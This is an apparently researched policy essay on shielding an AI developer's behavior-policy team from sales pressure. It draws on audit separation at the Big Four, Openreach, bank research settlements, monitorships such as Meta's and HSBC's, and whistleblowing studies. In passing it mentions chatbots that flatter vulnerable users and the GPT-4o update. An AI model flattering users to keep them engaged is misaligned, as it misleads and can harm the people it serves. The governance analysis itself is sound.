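The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit most of Britain's large companies and also sell tax advice and consulting. An auditor who challenges a company's accounts may upset a customer that the firm's consultants want to keep. After several large companies collapsed in the 2010s, Britain's competition authority proposed strongly separating auditing from the rest of each firm.

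The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, published principles in July 2020 for the "operational separation" of audit practices from the rest of their firms. *What is Operational Separation?*, by the auditing policy center CPIA, summarizes them. Each firm keeps its audit practice under the same brand but gives it a board with a majority of independent members. Audit work must bring in at least 75% of the practice's revenue. The practice pays market prices for help from the rest of the firm and publishes its own profit and loss account. Neither the practice nor the rest of the firm may give the other a lasting, material subsidy. Pay in the practice must reward good audits and must not reward passing sales to other parts of the firm.

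The Big Four submitted plans by October 2020 and completed the transition by late 2024. The hardest decisions were which specialists to place inside the audit practice and what to charge for the work of the others. An AI developer would have much the same difficulty with the engineers who build reward signals, because they serve both the behavior-policy team and the product side.

The government had promised legislation to let a new regulator design and enforce operational separation, with a reserve power to impose a full split, but it dropped the bill in January 2026. The FRC has legal powers to inspect audits, but the separation depends on the firms' agreement. The firms may well keep it, since they have already paid most of the setup costs and say they are happy with the result, but they no longer face the prospect of a forced split if they weaken it.

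When the FRC published its principles, it also undertook to assess each year, after the transition, whether the firms were achieving the aims of separation. Its annual reviews provide much better evidence about audits than about independence. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2025* (2025) welcomes operational separation in its foreword, and its main results are grades for individual audits at the six largest firms:

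| Inspection year | Audits needing no more than limited improvements | The same, for FTSE 350 companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2020/21 | 70% | 77% |
| 2021/22 | 74% | 88% |
| 2022/23 | 76% | 81% |
| 2023/24 | 74% | 87% |
| 2024/25 | 86% | 85% |

The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) describes audit quality as broadly stable, with sustained improvement at the largest firms, but not yet consistently high. Inspectors still find problems, including with ethics and independence. The review's executive summary doesn't mention operational separation, and the FRC's supervisors do and report much of their work in private. An outsider can therefore learn how many audits passed, but little about whether consultants pressured auditors.

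### Did separation improve the audits?

It may have helped, but no one can tell from the figures how much. Most of the rise came in a single year, and the results for FTSE 350 companies, the larger listed ones, have hardly changed since 2021/22. The FRC picks audits by risk and inspected only 104 at the six firms in 2024/25, so it warns against treating the grades as a measure of all the firms' work.

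Two of the six firms, Forvis Mazars and BDO, could serve as a rough comparison group because they are outside the Big Four and did not have to separate. Forvis Mazars rose from 44% to 90% in one year, more than separation could plausibly explain at any firm, while BDO rose from 38% to only 50%. Inspectors examined ten audits at one firm and 14 at the other, so chance could account for much of these changes. The comparison is also imperfect because some firms outside the Big Four voluntarily adopted parts of the scheme.

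Over the same period, the firms invested heavily in quality, a new quality management standard took effect, and the FRC changed how it supervised and punished auditors. CPIA acknowledges that it is hard to tell which improvements came from separation alone. Its favorable view relies mostly on what the firms and their independent board members told it, and some of those members warned against overstating their own influence.

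Critics think only a full split between auditing and consulting would work, and a House of Commons committee called for one in 2019. Under operational separation, auditors and consultants still share a brand and top leadership, so they all lose if the firm offends a valuable client. Rules on pay and internal prices can reduce this shared interest but not remove it, and someone has to keep enforcing them. After a full split, auditors would have no consulting colleagues to protect.

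Supporters of the milder version reply that auditors need ready access to tax and valuation experts. EY's experience partly supports them. The firm planned a worldwide split but abandoned it in 2023, after its partners failed to agree on matters including how much of the tax business should stay with the auditors. A full split would also leave the main conflict of interest, because the audited company would still pay the auditor.

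For an AI developer, the supporters have the better argument. A separate company could write a list of rules, but much of behavior policy consists of reward signals and training choices, which outsiders would have trouble setting without access to the training. A behavior-policy team also has no customers of its own, so someone else would have to fund it. The more useful parts of the British scheme are the independent board and the ban on rewarding people for another unit's sales. But unless these had a legal basis, a developer could drop both if they became expensive.

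### Openreach and BT

Openreach runs the phone and broadband network that serves most British homes. It belongs to BT, which sells broadband to the public, and BT's competitors, such as Sky, use the same network. BT could gain by giving competitors slower repairs or by building new lines where its own retail business wanted them.

In 2005 BT gave undertakings to run Openreach as a separate division and to offer competitors the same products on the same terms. A decade later Ofcom, the communications regulator, concluded that BT could still influence Openreach's big decisions, especially on strategy and investment. BT agreed in 2017 to turn Openreach into a company within the group, with its own staff and brand, and a board with a majority of independent directors. BT still owns it and sets its overall budget.

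Ofcom monitors Openreach's structure, processes and outcomes. On structure, it looks at who sits on Openreach's board and who its chief executive reports to. On process, it checks whether Openreach makes its own plans within the budget, consults competitors before investing, and keeps their confidential plans from BT. The outcomes include whether competitors get the same service as BT, which Ofcom can measure by comparing installation and repair times.

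Ofcom's reports since 2017 describe arrangements that mostly work as intended, with some lapses, such as confidential information reaching BT staff who should not have seen it. Ofcom has also monitored BT's part in Openreach's financial planning, which is the hardest area to judge because a parent company is entitled to some say over its money.

The first attempt is more instructive for AI. BT's competitors could get equal terms on each order while BT still influenced what Openreach built. An AI developer could likewise treat every exception request fairly while its commercial leaders decided which safety tests the behavior-policy team could afford. A verifier would need to examine budget decisions as well as individual requests.

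Ofcom can also compare the service that BT and its competitors receive, because they order the same repairs. Two customers of an AI developer rarely make the same request with the same safeguards. BT's competitors are also large companies with the staff and motive to complain, while a free user who gets a worse answer than a business customer will probably never know.

### Who could examine an AI developer

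No regulator is required to examine each year whether sales influence an AI developer's behavior-policy decisions. Several regulators could demand some of the evidence, and they differ more in their mandates than in their powers.

| Body | What it can demand | Does its mandate reach pay and reporting lines? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Documents, answers, and access to models and source code | Only where they bear on duties under the AI Act |
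| State attorneys general | Documents and sworn testimony, in an investigation | Yes, if relevant to suspected deception or another violation |
| Federal Trade Commission | The same, plus special reports without a suspected violation | Yes |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Regular disclosures from listed companies, and documents and testimony in an investigation | Top executives' pay routinely, the rest if relevant to a suspected violation of securities law |
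| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Nothing, because developers submit models for testing voluntarily | No |

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can request any information it needs to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, it can run its own evaluation of the model, with access to source code if necessary, and appoint independent experts to help. It can restrict a model or order its withdrawal. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving misleading answers as well as for breaching the main rules.

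These powers are strong but mainly concern models and risks. The Commission could ask for a bonus plan if it suspected that the plan was undermining a developer's management of systemic risk, and it could cite the code of practice's passages on staff independence and incentives as a reason. It would have difficulty justifying the same request over a chatbot that flatters people. The act's chapter on general-purpose models also doesn't expressly provide for interviewing employees or entering offices, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act provides for both in investigations of very large online platforms and search engines.

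**State attorneys general** can usually subpoena documents and take sworn testimony before they file a lawsuit. If one suspected that OpenAI's promise of "answer independence" was false, pay files and records of reporting lines would be obvious things to request. Regular meetings with OpenAI also give the California attorney general's staff a chance to notice something worth investigating. But an investigation normally requires a suspected violation, and the public may learn nothing from it unless it ends in a lawsuit or settlement. An investigation also wouldn't produce the regular record that lets SEC staff check whether last year's problem has gone away.

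Among federal bodies, the FTC has the most suitable power. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can order companies to file special reports on their business and management even when it doesn't suspect a violation. In September 2025 it used this power to question seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and xAI, about companion chatbots. It asked each company, in the same order, how it makes money from user engagement and how it develops and approves its chatbots' characters.

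Such studies can take years. The FTC ordered reports from social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024. The agency cannot reveal trade secrets, and whether it starts a study depends on its leaders' priorities.

The **SEC** does not examine ordinary listed companies the way it examines rating agencies. A listed developer must disclose how it pays its top executives. That would show whether the chief executive's bonus depends on user growth, but not what the head of behavior policy earns, unless that person is one of those executives. If the developer told investors that sales had no influence on its model's rules, the SEC could investigate whether that was true, but a careful developer would leave that claim out of its prospectus.

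The **Center for AI Standards and Innovation**, part of the Commerce Department, tests models for dangerous capabilities such as help with cyberattacks. It has technical staff, which the other US agencies largely lack, but its agreements with developers cover the models and not the people who decide how the models behave.

An annual examination with a legal right to see pay records and messages would need a new law, and the eight review areas in the rating-agency statute would be a reasonable first draft of its scope. For a single inquiry, the FTC could use its existing power under section 6(b) to order the leading developers to hand over a year of approval histories, bonus plans, and policy exceptions, along with the revenue from each customer. The FTC would have to rely on what the companies filed unless it followed up with subpoenas, but it would be the first outsider to see those records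 side by side.

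## Independent monitors and auditors under settlements

An annual examination of an AI developer would need a new law, but a settlement can give an outsider access to the company under existing law. When a regulator or attorney general accuses a company of breaking the law, the company may settle by giving undertakings, which are promises about its future conduct. An independent monitor then checks for a fixed term whether the company keeps them. Some settlements give much the same job another title, such as auditor or compliance consultant.

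An undertaking can cover bonuses and reporting lines that no AI law mentions, because the authorities and the developer negotiate its terms. But the authorities need grounds to sue a developer before they can bargain for a monitor.

### How a monitorship works

Suppose a state settles with an AI developer over a chatbot that flattered vulnerable users, and the developer promises that nobody with a growth target will approve a reward signal. The two sides must first agree on a monitor. Typically the company proposes candidates, the government accepts or rejects them, and the company pays the monitor. *Out of Site, Out of Mind* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023), a study of monitors at large US companies, notes that they are often former prosecutors. A former prosecutor knows how to question people about a launch, but would need engineers to explain whether a change in reward weights mattered.

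The settlement also sets the monitor's mandate, which can range from giving advice to ordering changes. Companies understandably push for narrower mandates. When the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb settled a securities fraud case in 2005, its monitor could require the company to take any step he thought necessary to comply. He also uncovered antitrust violations unrelated to the original case, and the chief executive lost his job.

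Next, the monitor writes a work plan that lists the documents, interviews and tests, and the company and the government comment on it. A company can use this stage to narrow the plan without refusing any request. For example, the AI developer might argue that its undertaking covers who approves a reward signal but not who designs the user tests. That would remove the most important evidence about the GPT-4o launch from the plan.

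Under the settlement, the company must give the monitor records and access to its employees. The usual exception is material under legal privilege, which protects confidential legal advice. A developer could try to stretch this exception by inviting a lawyer to every launch meeting, although a business discussion does not become privileged just because a lawyer is in the room. A monitor has no subpoena power, but can report a refusal to the government, which can go back to court.

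Many companies see the monitor's draft findings before the government does. They can correct errors, which is reasonable, but they can also bargain over the wording. At Bristol-Myers Squibb, however, senior managers could read the monitor's quarterly reports only after the Justice Department had reviewed them. The final report normally includes recommendations, and the company either adopts them or explains why it won't. The monitor leaves at the end of the term unless the government has found breaches and obtains an extension.

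### What twelve investment banks promised

The closest precedent for separating an AI developer's behavior-policy team from its sellers is the Global Research Analyst Settlement. It addressed the same conflict as the SEC's certification rule for stock analysts. Investigators had found internal emails in which analysts disparaged companies they were recommending to the public. Ten banks settled in 2003 and two more in 2004. The first ten and two star analysts paid $894 million, according to the SEC's *Federal Court Approves Global Research Analyst Settlement*.

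The undertakings are in an addendum to the court judgments. The table summarizes the main ones from the 2003 text (the State of Maine's *Addendum A* for Bear Stearns) and the 2004 text (the SEC's *Addendum A*). The two versions are nearly identical on these points.

| Subject | What each bank undertook | Who checked it regularly |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting lines | Research never reports to or through investment banking. | Nobody named |
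| Pay | Bankers have no say in analysts' pay, which cannot depend on banking revenue. A significant part of a lead analyst's pay depends on measured quality and accuracy. | A board committee on pay, once a year |
| Budget | Senior managers outside banking set the research budget, without regard to banking revenue. | The board's audit committee, once a year |
| Contacts | Bankers may ask analysts about deals only through research managers or with legal or compliance staff present. | The manager or chaperone, at the time |
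| Choice of companies to cover | Bankers have no say, and possible banking revenue does not count. | Nobody named |
| Changes of rating | A committee without bankers reviews each change, beforehand where practicable. | The same committee |

Each bank also had to keep analysts and bankers physically apart, give research its own legal and compliance staff, and tell employees to immediately report any attempt to influence an analyst. The bank could not do indirectly anything the addendum prohibited. An AI developer could adopt most of these terms by changing only the nouns.

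When a bank's commitment committee discussed a possible deal, the bankers working on it could attend and hear the analysts' views, but the bank also had to give the analysts a chance to speak to the committee without those bankers in the room. A similar rule would have been especially useful before the GPT-4o update. A launch committee at an AI developer could hear from the testers after the product executives had left, and a tester who only felt that a model was slightly off might then say so more plainly.

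The settlement left some of the conflict in place. The head of research and the head of investment banking could share a boss, provided that the boss had no direct responsibility for banking. Analysts' pay and the research budget could both reflect the firm's overall results, to which banking contributed. Banks could not consider revenue when choosing individual companies to cover, but they could when choosing whole categories, and the addendum gives "all issuers underwritten by the firm" as an example. A bank could therefore decide to write research on every company whose shares it had sold. An AI developer with the same clause could grant an exception to all enterprise customers without discussing the value of any particular account.

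The settlement also separated research from investment banking but not from the rest of the firm. A bank could still consult its sales staff, who sell stocks to investors, when it judged the quality of an analyst's work. An AI developer would repeat this mistake if its undertakings did not cover product managers with usage targets.

Two of the undertakings helped investors without anyone having to work out why an analyst liked a stock. Each bank had to publish its analysts' ratings, price targets and earnings forecasts every quarter, which gave outsiders data to check. For five years, each bank also had to offer its US customers research from at least three independent providers.

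### Who checked the banks

Each bank hired an independent monitor acceptable to five authorities: the SEC's staff, two stock-market regulators, the president of the state securities regulators' association, and the New York attorney general. The bank could not dismiss the monitor without the SEC staff's written approval. For three years after the engagement ended, the monitor could not work for the bank in any professional role. These were good protections, although the bank still paid the monitor's fees.

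The monitor had to give "reasonable assurance" about whether the bank had put effective policies and procedures in place to comply. The bank had to adopt all of the monitor's recommendations, but it could propose an alternative to any it thought too burdensome. If the bank and the monitor could not agree, the SEC's staff would decide.

The schedule was much weaker than the terms. For the ten banks that settled in 2003, the monitor's review began 18 months after the judgment, and the report was due by the end of the 24th month. The two later banks had the same deadline of October 31, 2005, although their judgments came in September 2004. Every bank knew in advance when its monitor would arrive. In 2008 each bank had to certify that it had complied in all material respects or describe where it had not. Neither version of the addendum provided for a second outside review, although the undertakings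 lasted until 2025.

Regulators could still look at the banks in ordinary inspections, and the board committees were supposed to keep up their annual reviews. Under the settlement itself, however, an outsider checked about six months of 22 years. The monitors' findings also stayed private, so the public cannot learn from their reports whether the chaperones were present. The addendum placed the reports under an exemption from the federal freedom-of-information law. It also stated that they would not count as a public agency's records under a rule of evidence, which would have made them harder for investors suing a bank to use.

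### How the undertakings ended

From the start, the parties expected to replace the undertakings with general rules. After about five years, the SEC had to agree to change any term that a rule had not replaced, unless it thought the change was against the public interest. A court also had to approve the change.

In 2010 the banks and the SEC jointly asked the court for changes to the settlement, and Judge William Pauley accepted all but one, according to McGuireWoods' *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2010). Rubenstein's *Limits On Analyst-Banker Communications Remain* (2010) reports that Pauley refused to ease the limits on some conversations between analysts and bankers. A regulator and the companies it oversees can come to agree that a safeguard is a nuisance, and in this case the limits remained only because the court had to approve the change.

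The banks tried again in June and December 2025, asking to end all the remaining settlement terms. The SEC (2025) consented on December 5, citing the expectation in the original judgments and FINRA's Rule 2241, which has governed conflicts of interest between analysts and bankers since 2015. The court approved the request this time.

FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, defended the decision in *Time to Move On*. He wrote that the settlement covered only 12 banks, several of which no longer exist, whereas Rule 2241 also covers more than 250 other firms that do some research. The rule bars bankers from reviewing draft research, supervising analysts or influencing their pay. Unlike the settlement, it also deals with conflicts unrelated to investment banking. Regulators wrote the rule after public comment, so they can amend it the same way.

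In *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda argued that the old restrictions had helped to reduce research on small and medium-sized companies. Coverage has shrunk, but that could have several causes, and Uyeda mentions one of them, conflicting European rules on how investors pay for research. His argument would be stronger if coverage had fallen more at the 12 banks in the settlement than at other firms, but he doesn't make that comparison.

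Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC in the 1990s, objected in the Wall Street Journal that the change might make analysts corrupt again. As Cook describes the article, Levitt was particularly worried about losing the chaperones. FINRA's rule requires barriers between analysts and bankers but lets each firm decide when someone should supervise their conversations.

Cook replied with an episode from 2014 that Levitt had used as a warning. An analyst at a bank outside the settlement had improperly helped to solicit work on a planned share offering, and FINRA punished the bank under FINRA's own rules. It also punished several settlement banks whose analysts had done the same thing for the same offering, so the undertakings had evidently not stopped them. The episode is strong evidence against the view that the chaperones were indispensable, but it can't show how many other improper conversations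 they prevented.

Cook also points out that regulators brought none of their later research cases under the settlement. He infers that the general rules, rather than the settlement, were constraining the firms. It could equally mean that nobody was checking compliance with the undertakings after the monitors left.

Two SEC directors also answered Levitt, calling the settlement a stopgap and the defense of it "nostalgia over progress". Lofchie, in *SEC Directors Defend Expiration of Global Research Analyst Settlement*, agrees with them. He thinks the rules on analysts' pay and on how banks choose which companies to cover should also be eliminated, or at least reduced, because they discourage useful research.

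Cook and the directors have the better argument about scope. If only one AI developer settled, it would carry costs that its competitors avoided, and customers who wanted looser rules could go elsewhere. Levitt still had a point about the chaperones, who were the only people in a position to notice informal pressure as it happened. An AI developer could realistically supervise any conversation between its behavior-policy and sales staff about a pending exception, since such conversations should be rare. It couldn't supervise every conversation between behavior-policy and product staff, who may work on the same training run all day.

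### Meta's auditor

The newest model is a consent judgment, a court-enforceable settlement over the effects of Facebook and Instagram on young people. States had accused Meta of designing features that drive compulsive use. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a bipartisan coalition of 51 attorneys general. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the judgment on August 26, 2026, the day the parties asked her to, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*.

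JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that an independent auditor will review whether Meta complies with the settlement. The auditor gets access to relevant data, systems, records and staff, except for privileged material, and reports to a bipartisan committee of state attorneys general. The public gets summaries of the findings, and the courts keep the power to enforce the terms.

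This improves on the bank settlement in two ways. The public will see at least part of what the auditor finds. The committee may also be harder to capture or dissolve than a single agency, because its members answer to different voters and belong to both parties.

But the terms that JURIST describes cover the product, not the organization. None of them determines who at Meta decides on new features or what earns a bonus. Under the terms, teenagers will generally have a combined limit of two hours a day on the two apps and no access from midnight to 6 a.m. Meta must also restrict notifications at night and during school hours, strengthen its age checks, hide like counts by default, offer a non-personalized feed, and restrict some filters that alter a person's appearance. An auditor can check most of these requirements with test accounts and system logs.

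The auditor could in principle use its access to staff and records to investigate those questions, but in practice the word "relevant" limits that access to matters tied to the terms of the judgment. If Meta's age checks were failing, the auditor could reasonably ask whether someone had weakened them to keep usage up. A general request for the product team's bonus plan would be harder to justify.

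Product terms can limit harm whatever the company's motives are. A two-hour cap directly reduces the usage that growth staff want to increase, and an auditor can confirm the cap without having to determine anyone's motives. An AI developer could accept a comparable term, such as never releasing a model that fails a fixed test for sycophancy. But the company writes new rules and reward signals for every model, so anyone drafting the settlement would have to anticipate which ones commercial pressure might distort. An undertaking about who makes the decisions would also cover rules that nobody has thought of yet.

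### Fewer violations while the monitor is there

Gallo, Lynch and Tomy provide the best evidence on whether monitors change a company's conduct. They collected 193 agreements from 2001 to 2019 in which the Justice Department agreed to defer or drop the prosecution of a company listed on a US stock market. Foreign bribery was the most common offense. Of these agreements, 59 required a monitor.

They then counted each company's violations across many areas of law, including accounting, antitrust, employment and the environment. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in that count at companies with a monitor to the change at companies without one. This removes any constant difference between the two groups and any trend they share.

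Companies with a monitor committed 18% to 25% fewer violations than the comparison companies while the monitor was on site. After the monitor left, violations returned to their earlier level.

Gallo and colleagues translate the reduction into 8 to 12 fewer violations, based on an average of 46 per company over the whole sample period. This probably overstates the benefit, because the period covers about two decades and the average agreement lasted only 30 months. At a steady rate, a company would commit about six violations in that time, and a monitor would prevent one or perhaps two of them.

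Prosecutors don't assign monitors at random, which could skew the comparison. They were more likely to require one when the offense was severe and less likely when the company had reported itself. Gallo and colleagues therefore matched companies on their characteristics and the text of their agreements, and the result held. They also argue that the choice depended partly on which administration was in office, which has little to do with how a particular company would have behaved. Both make the result more credible, but neither can rule out a hidden difference between the groups.

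Regulators might also have gone easier on a company that already had a monitor. The researchers tested this on companies that the Environmental Protection Agency inspects and found no drop in inspections during the monitor's term. That is reassuring for pollution but less so for fraud or bribery, which are easier to hide. The study can count only detected violations, so a monitor who helped expose more of them would look less effective than he was, and a company that learned to hide its violations better would look more honest than it was.

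Gallo and colleagues also investigated why the improvement faded. They used machine learning to score how executives talked about ethics and compliance in the unscripted part of calls with investors. The scores rose while the monitor was there and later fell back, and statistically they accounted for the drop in violations. But the researchers acknowledge that executives may only have been displaying commitment while the government was paying attention. The changes in scores lasted longer where the monitor had done similar work before or stayed longer.

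Monitors were also expensive, with a direct cost of roughly 2% of a company's net income. Companies with monitors became less innovative, as measured by their patents, and this decline persisted after the monitor left. An AI developer would surely raise the decline in any negotiation over a monitor.

The study doesn't measure sales influence, which mostly breaks no law, and it covered large, listed companies. Even so, the pattern is discouraging for a plan that relies on one monitor for two or three years. The developer might release several generations of models under careful supervision, then let its product executives back into the approval process once the monitor leaves.

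### The fight over HSBC's report

Monitors' reports on US companies rarely become public, and those that do are often heavily redacted. The best-known attempt to change this concerned HSBC, which in 2012 paid $1.9 billion and accepted a monitor to settle accusations that it had let drug cartels launder money and had broken sanctions. A customer later asked the court in Brooklyn for the monitor's report, and in 2016 Judge John Gleeson ordered a redacted version released.

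HSBC and the Justice Department appealed. They argued that the report would show criminals where the bank's defenses were weak, and that employees would be less candid with a monitor who might publish what they said. In 2017 an appeals court ruled for them on the narrower ground that the report was not a judicial document, because Gleeson had no continuing role in supervising the agreement. The public therefore had no right to see it. Journalists tried again under the freedom-of-information law. In 2024 another appeals court told the judge in that case to look more carefully at whether disclosure would cause foreseeable harm.

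The objections have some merit for an AI developer. A monitor's report might reveal how to defeat a model's safeguards against weapons or cyberattacks, and employees who complain about a senior colleague need protection. But a monitor could report, without helping criminals, that a product executive had overruled the behavior-policy team four times. An agreement could require a public version of the report that includes every finding about who made decisions but omits technical details and the names of junior staff.

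The ruling also gives states a reason to prefer a consent judgment to a private agreement. When a court keeps the power to enforce the terms, as in Meta's case, the public would have a stronger claim to see a report that the judge uses to decide a dispute.

### Changing federal policy

Federal support for monitors has changed with each administration. The Justice Department issued its first guidelines on choosing them in 2008, and about a third of its corporate agreements under President Obama required one. Companies complained about the cost and about monitors who exceeded their mandates. In 2018, under President Trump, the department told prosecutors that many settlements would not need a monitor. The Biden administration reversed that policy in 2021.

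In May 2025 the department's Criminal Division changed direction again, telling prosecutors in a new policy to require a monitor only when the benefits outweigh the costs, and to fit the monitor's mandate closely to the misconduct. Prosecutors must consider how likely the offense is to recur, how good the company's own controls are, and whether another government body already supervises it. The division also caps monitors' hourly rates, requires a budget for the work, and expects the monitor, the company and prosecutors to meet at least twice a year.

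Some of this is sensible. An unlimited budget gives a monitor a reason to keep finding things to look at, and regular meetings can catch a misunderstanding early. The question about other supervision would favor appointing a monitor at an AI developer, since no regulator routinely examines how these companies make behavior policy. But a narrow mandate could be a serious problem. If prosecutors charged a developer over a single harmful release, its monitor might have no authority to look at bonuses or budget cuts that affect every release.

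The policy applies to criminal cases that this division handles. State attorneys general can still seek any terms a company will accept or a court will order, and so far they have shown more interest than federal prosecutors in how chatbots behave.

### Monitors for AI companies

Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that Florida's attorney general is promoting legislation under which a company could face heavy fines, payments to victims and a monitorship if its chatbot was involved in a crime. He has accused OpenAI of facilitating a deadly shooting at Florida State University.

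The proposal would at least lead companies to expect a monitor after a serious failure, which might make them more careful. But it applies only after a crime, and most sales influence would never lead to one. For example, a chatbot that flatters users so that they come back the next day would not trigger it. Any monitor appointed would probably concentrate on how the model responds to people planning violence, unless the law also required the monitor to find out who had approved those responses and under what pressure.

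A bankruptcy court has appointed an outsider, the data privacy expert Lucy Thompson, as consumer privacy ombudsman at Character Technologies, the company behind the companion app Character.AI. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026) calls her a "court-appointed monitor", but her formal title is more accurate. She will advise the court on any proposed sale that involves users' accounts, their chats or the company's AI assets. The states asked for the appointment because children had told the chatbots things they would not tell their parents, and a buyer might want those conversations.

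Thompson's appointment shows that a court can act quickly when a company's commercial interests conflict with its users' privacy. But she has no mandate to check how the company set its chatbots' rules, or whether a buyer would loosen them to earn back the purchase price.

The lawsuits that eight states filed against OpenAI in October are a more promising route to a monitor with the right mandate. In any settlement, the states could ask for an auditor who reports publicly and for undertakings on reporting lines, pay and contacts like those the banks gave. They would have to ask for these explicitly, since terms like Meta's would not cover them.

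## Internal records and employees as evidence

Even a monitor with full access depends on what people recorded. Formal arrangements produce documents, such as bonus plans and signed approvals, but informal pressure usually doesn't. If a product executive tells a tester in a corridor that a launch can't slip, the only traces may be a message the tester later sends to a colleague, someone's notes from the next meeting, and the memories of the two people involved. Messages are generally the best evidence, because people write them at the time and without a verifier in mind. Memories shift once people know how things turned out, but they may be the only record of a conversation. An outsider can obtain messages or recollections through legal compulsion or from an employee who chooses to share them.

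### The Merrill Lynch emails

The settlement with the investment banks grew out of one firm's emails. In April 2002, New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, accused Merrill Lynch of recommending internet companies' stocks to win their banking business, even though its own analysts privately disparaged those stocks.

Merrill's written rules appeared to separate research from investment banking. In its reply, Merrill Lynch (2002) said that its research department had not reported to investment banking for about two decades and that analysts' pay was "not tied directly" to banking deals. Investment Executive reported that the securities industry's trade association had endorsed the same reporting structure as a best practice. According to the SEC's *Complaint* against Henry Blodget, who led the internet analysts, Merrill's policy manual barred analysts, with a few exceptions, from telling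 bankers about a rating before publication.

The emails contradicted much of this. In October 2000 Blodget called the internet company InfoSpace a "piece of junk" while Merrill gave it the highest rating. In November a junior analyst wrote that the idea of independence from banking was "a big lie". Also that month, research managers asked every analyst to report what they had contributed to banking, and Blodget listed his group's part in more than 52 completed or potential deals. The SEC alleged that these contributions affected analysts' pay. Merrill's statement about pay may still have been literally true, because it included the word "directly".

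Spitzer got the emails through the Martin Act, New York's securities-fraud law. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 352* (Public.Law), the attorney general can open an investigation whenever he believes it is in the public interest, demand any papers he considers relevant, and question witnesses under oath. Anyone who defies a subpoena without reasonable cause commits a misdemeanor. Spitzer's staff reviewed more than 30,000 documents and examined close to twenty witnesses, according to an affidavit quoted in investors' *Consolidated and Amended Class Action Complaint*. The law covers only securities and commodities, so it would reach an AI developer mainly through what the company tells investors.

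The SEC had already inspected the largest firms, looking at analysts' pay and whether they reported to bankers, and had presented its findings in the summer of 2001. The analysts' private opinions came out only when Spitzer published the emails the following year.

### How much an email proves

Merrill objected that Spitzer had taken a few emails out of context from a continuous conversation. That objection is reasonable for the "piece of junk" email, which Blodget wrote after seeing a news article about InfoSpace's odd annual report. Later that morning, when a colleague told him the report wasn't as bad as the article suggested, he replied "Phew". The context makes the remark less damning, but it doesn't justify the rating, because Blodget still wanted to cut the price target from $100 to about $30.

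For another company, GoTo.com, the context made the evidence against Merrill stronger. Merrill's ratings had two numbers, one for the next year and one for the longer term, with 1 meaning "buy" and 3 meaning "neutral". In January 2001 research managers wanted to start GoTo at 3-2. A banker replied that he had thought the plan was to publish a 3-1 once the stock reached $10, and he doubted anyone wanted to see a 3-2. The stock passed $10 the next week, and Merrill published a 3-1. Blodget answered "nothin" when a client asked him what was interesting about GoTo apart from banking fees.

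The evidence on GoTo's later downgrade is more ambiguous. Merrill argued that its bankers would have preferred no downgrade and that the analyst didn't know of any pending banking deal. According to the SEC's timeline, GoTo told a banker on May 25 that it was leaning toward another firm, and an analyst drafted the downgrade a few hours later. Merrill published it on June 6, the day GoTo announced a list of underwriters that didn't include Merrill. The timing suggests retaliation, but the stock had also doubled in about a month, which is a legitimate reason to downgrade it. The complaint against Blodget cites no message in which a banker told the analysts about GoTo's choice.

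Emails can also reveal an unrecorded conversation. In November 2000 a Merrill analyst proposed downgrading three companies, including Aether, a banking client. Research managers then held a call at which the bankers argued against downgrading Aether. The SEC could reconstruct this from the emails around the call and from the result, because Merrill downgraded the other two companies but left Aether at the top rating. A verifier at an AI developer could similarly look for draft rules that changed after a meeting with sales staff when no new reason was recorded in the file.

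Merrill's chief executive soon apologized and conceded that the emails "fall far short of our professional standards", CNN/Money (2002) reported. In May the firm agreed to pay $100 million, according to Out-Law News' *Merrill Lynch agrees to e-mail monitoring and pays $100 million*. It did not admit wrongdoing. The terms in the Alabama Securities Commission's *Consent Order* (2002) required Merrill to have a system for monitoring electronic messages between bankers and analysts by the end of the year. Merrill also had to appoint an employee to whom analysts could take complaints about pressure. That employee served for only a year and reported to Merrill's general counsel, which may have discouraged some analysts from complaining to them.

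### Who brings fraud to light

Spitzer had to suspect Merrill before he could demand its emails. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied where such suspicions come from. They started with 2,171 securities class actions filed in US courts from 1996 to 2004. After removing small and foreign companies, dismissed suits and other weak or unsuitable cases, they had 216 alleged frauds at companies with more than $750 million in assets. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed each alleged fraud.

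Employees accounted for 17% of the cases, the press and regulators outside the financial markets for 13% each, auditors for 10%, and the SEC for 7%. When the researchers weighted cases by the size of fines and settlements, the press's share rose to 24%. The auditors' share of cases rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, so people whose job is to look for misconduct can get better at finding it.

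The employees' share may be too low, because journalists who broke stories could have had secret tips from employees. The study also left out cases about biased stock research, which are the closest to sales influence. Most of the companies it covered had settled without a court finding of fraud.

Money motivated some employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Successful claimants in the sample collected $46.7 million on average. Other employees came forward to avoid liability for a fraud they had been drawn into.

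Employees did not identify themselves in 45% of the cases they exposed. Of those who did, 82% alleged that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties as a result. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had made employees more likely to speak up.

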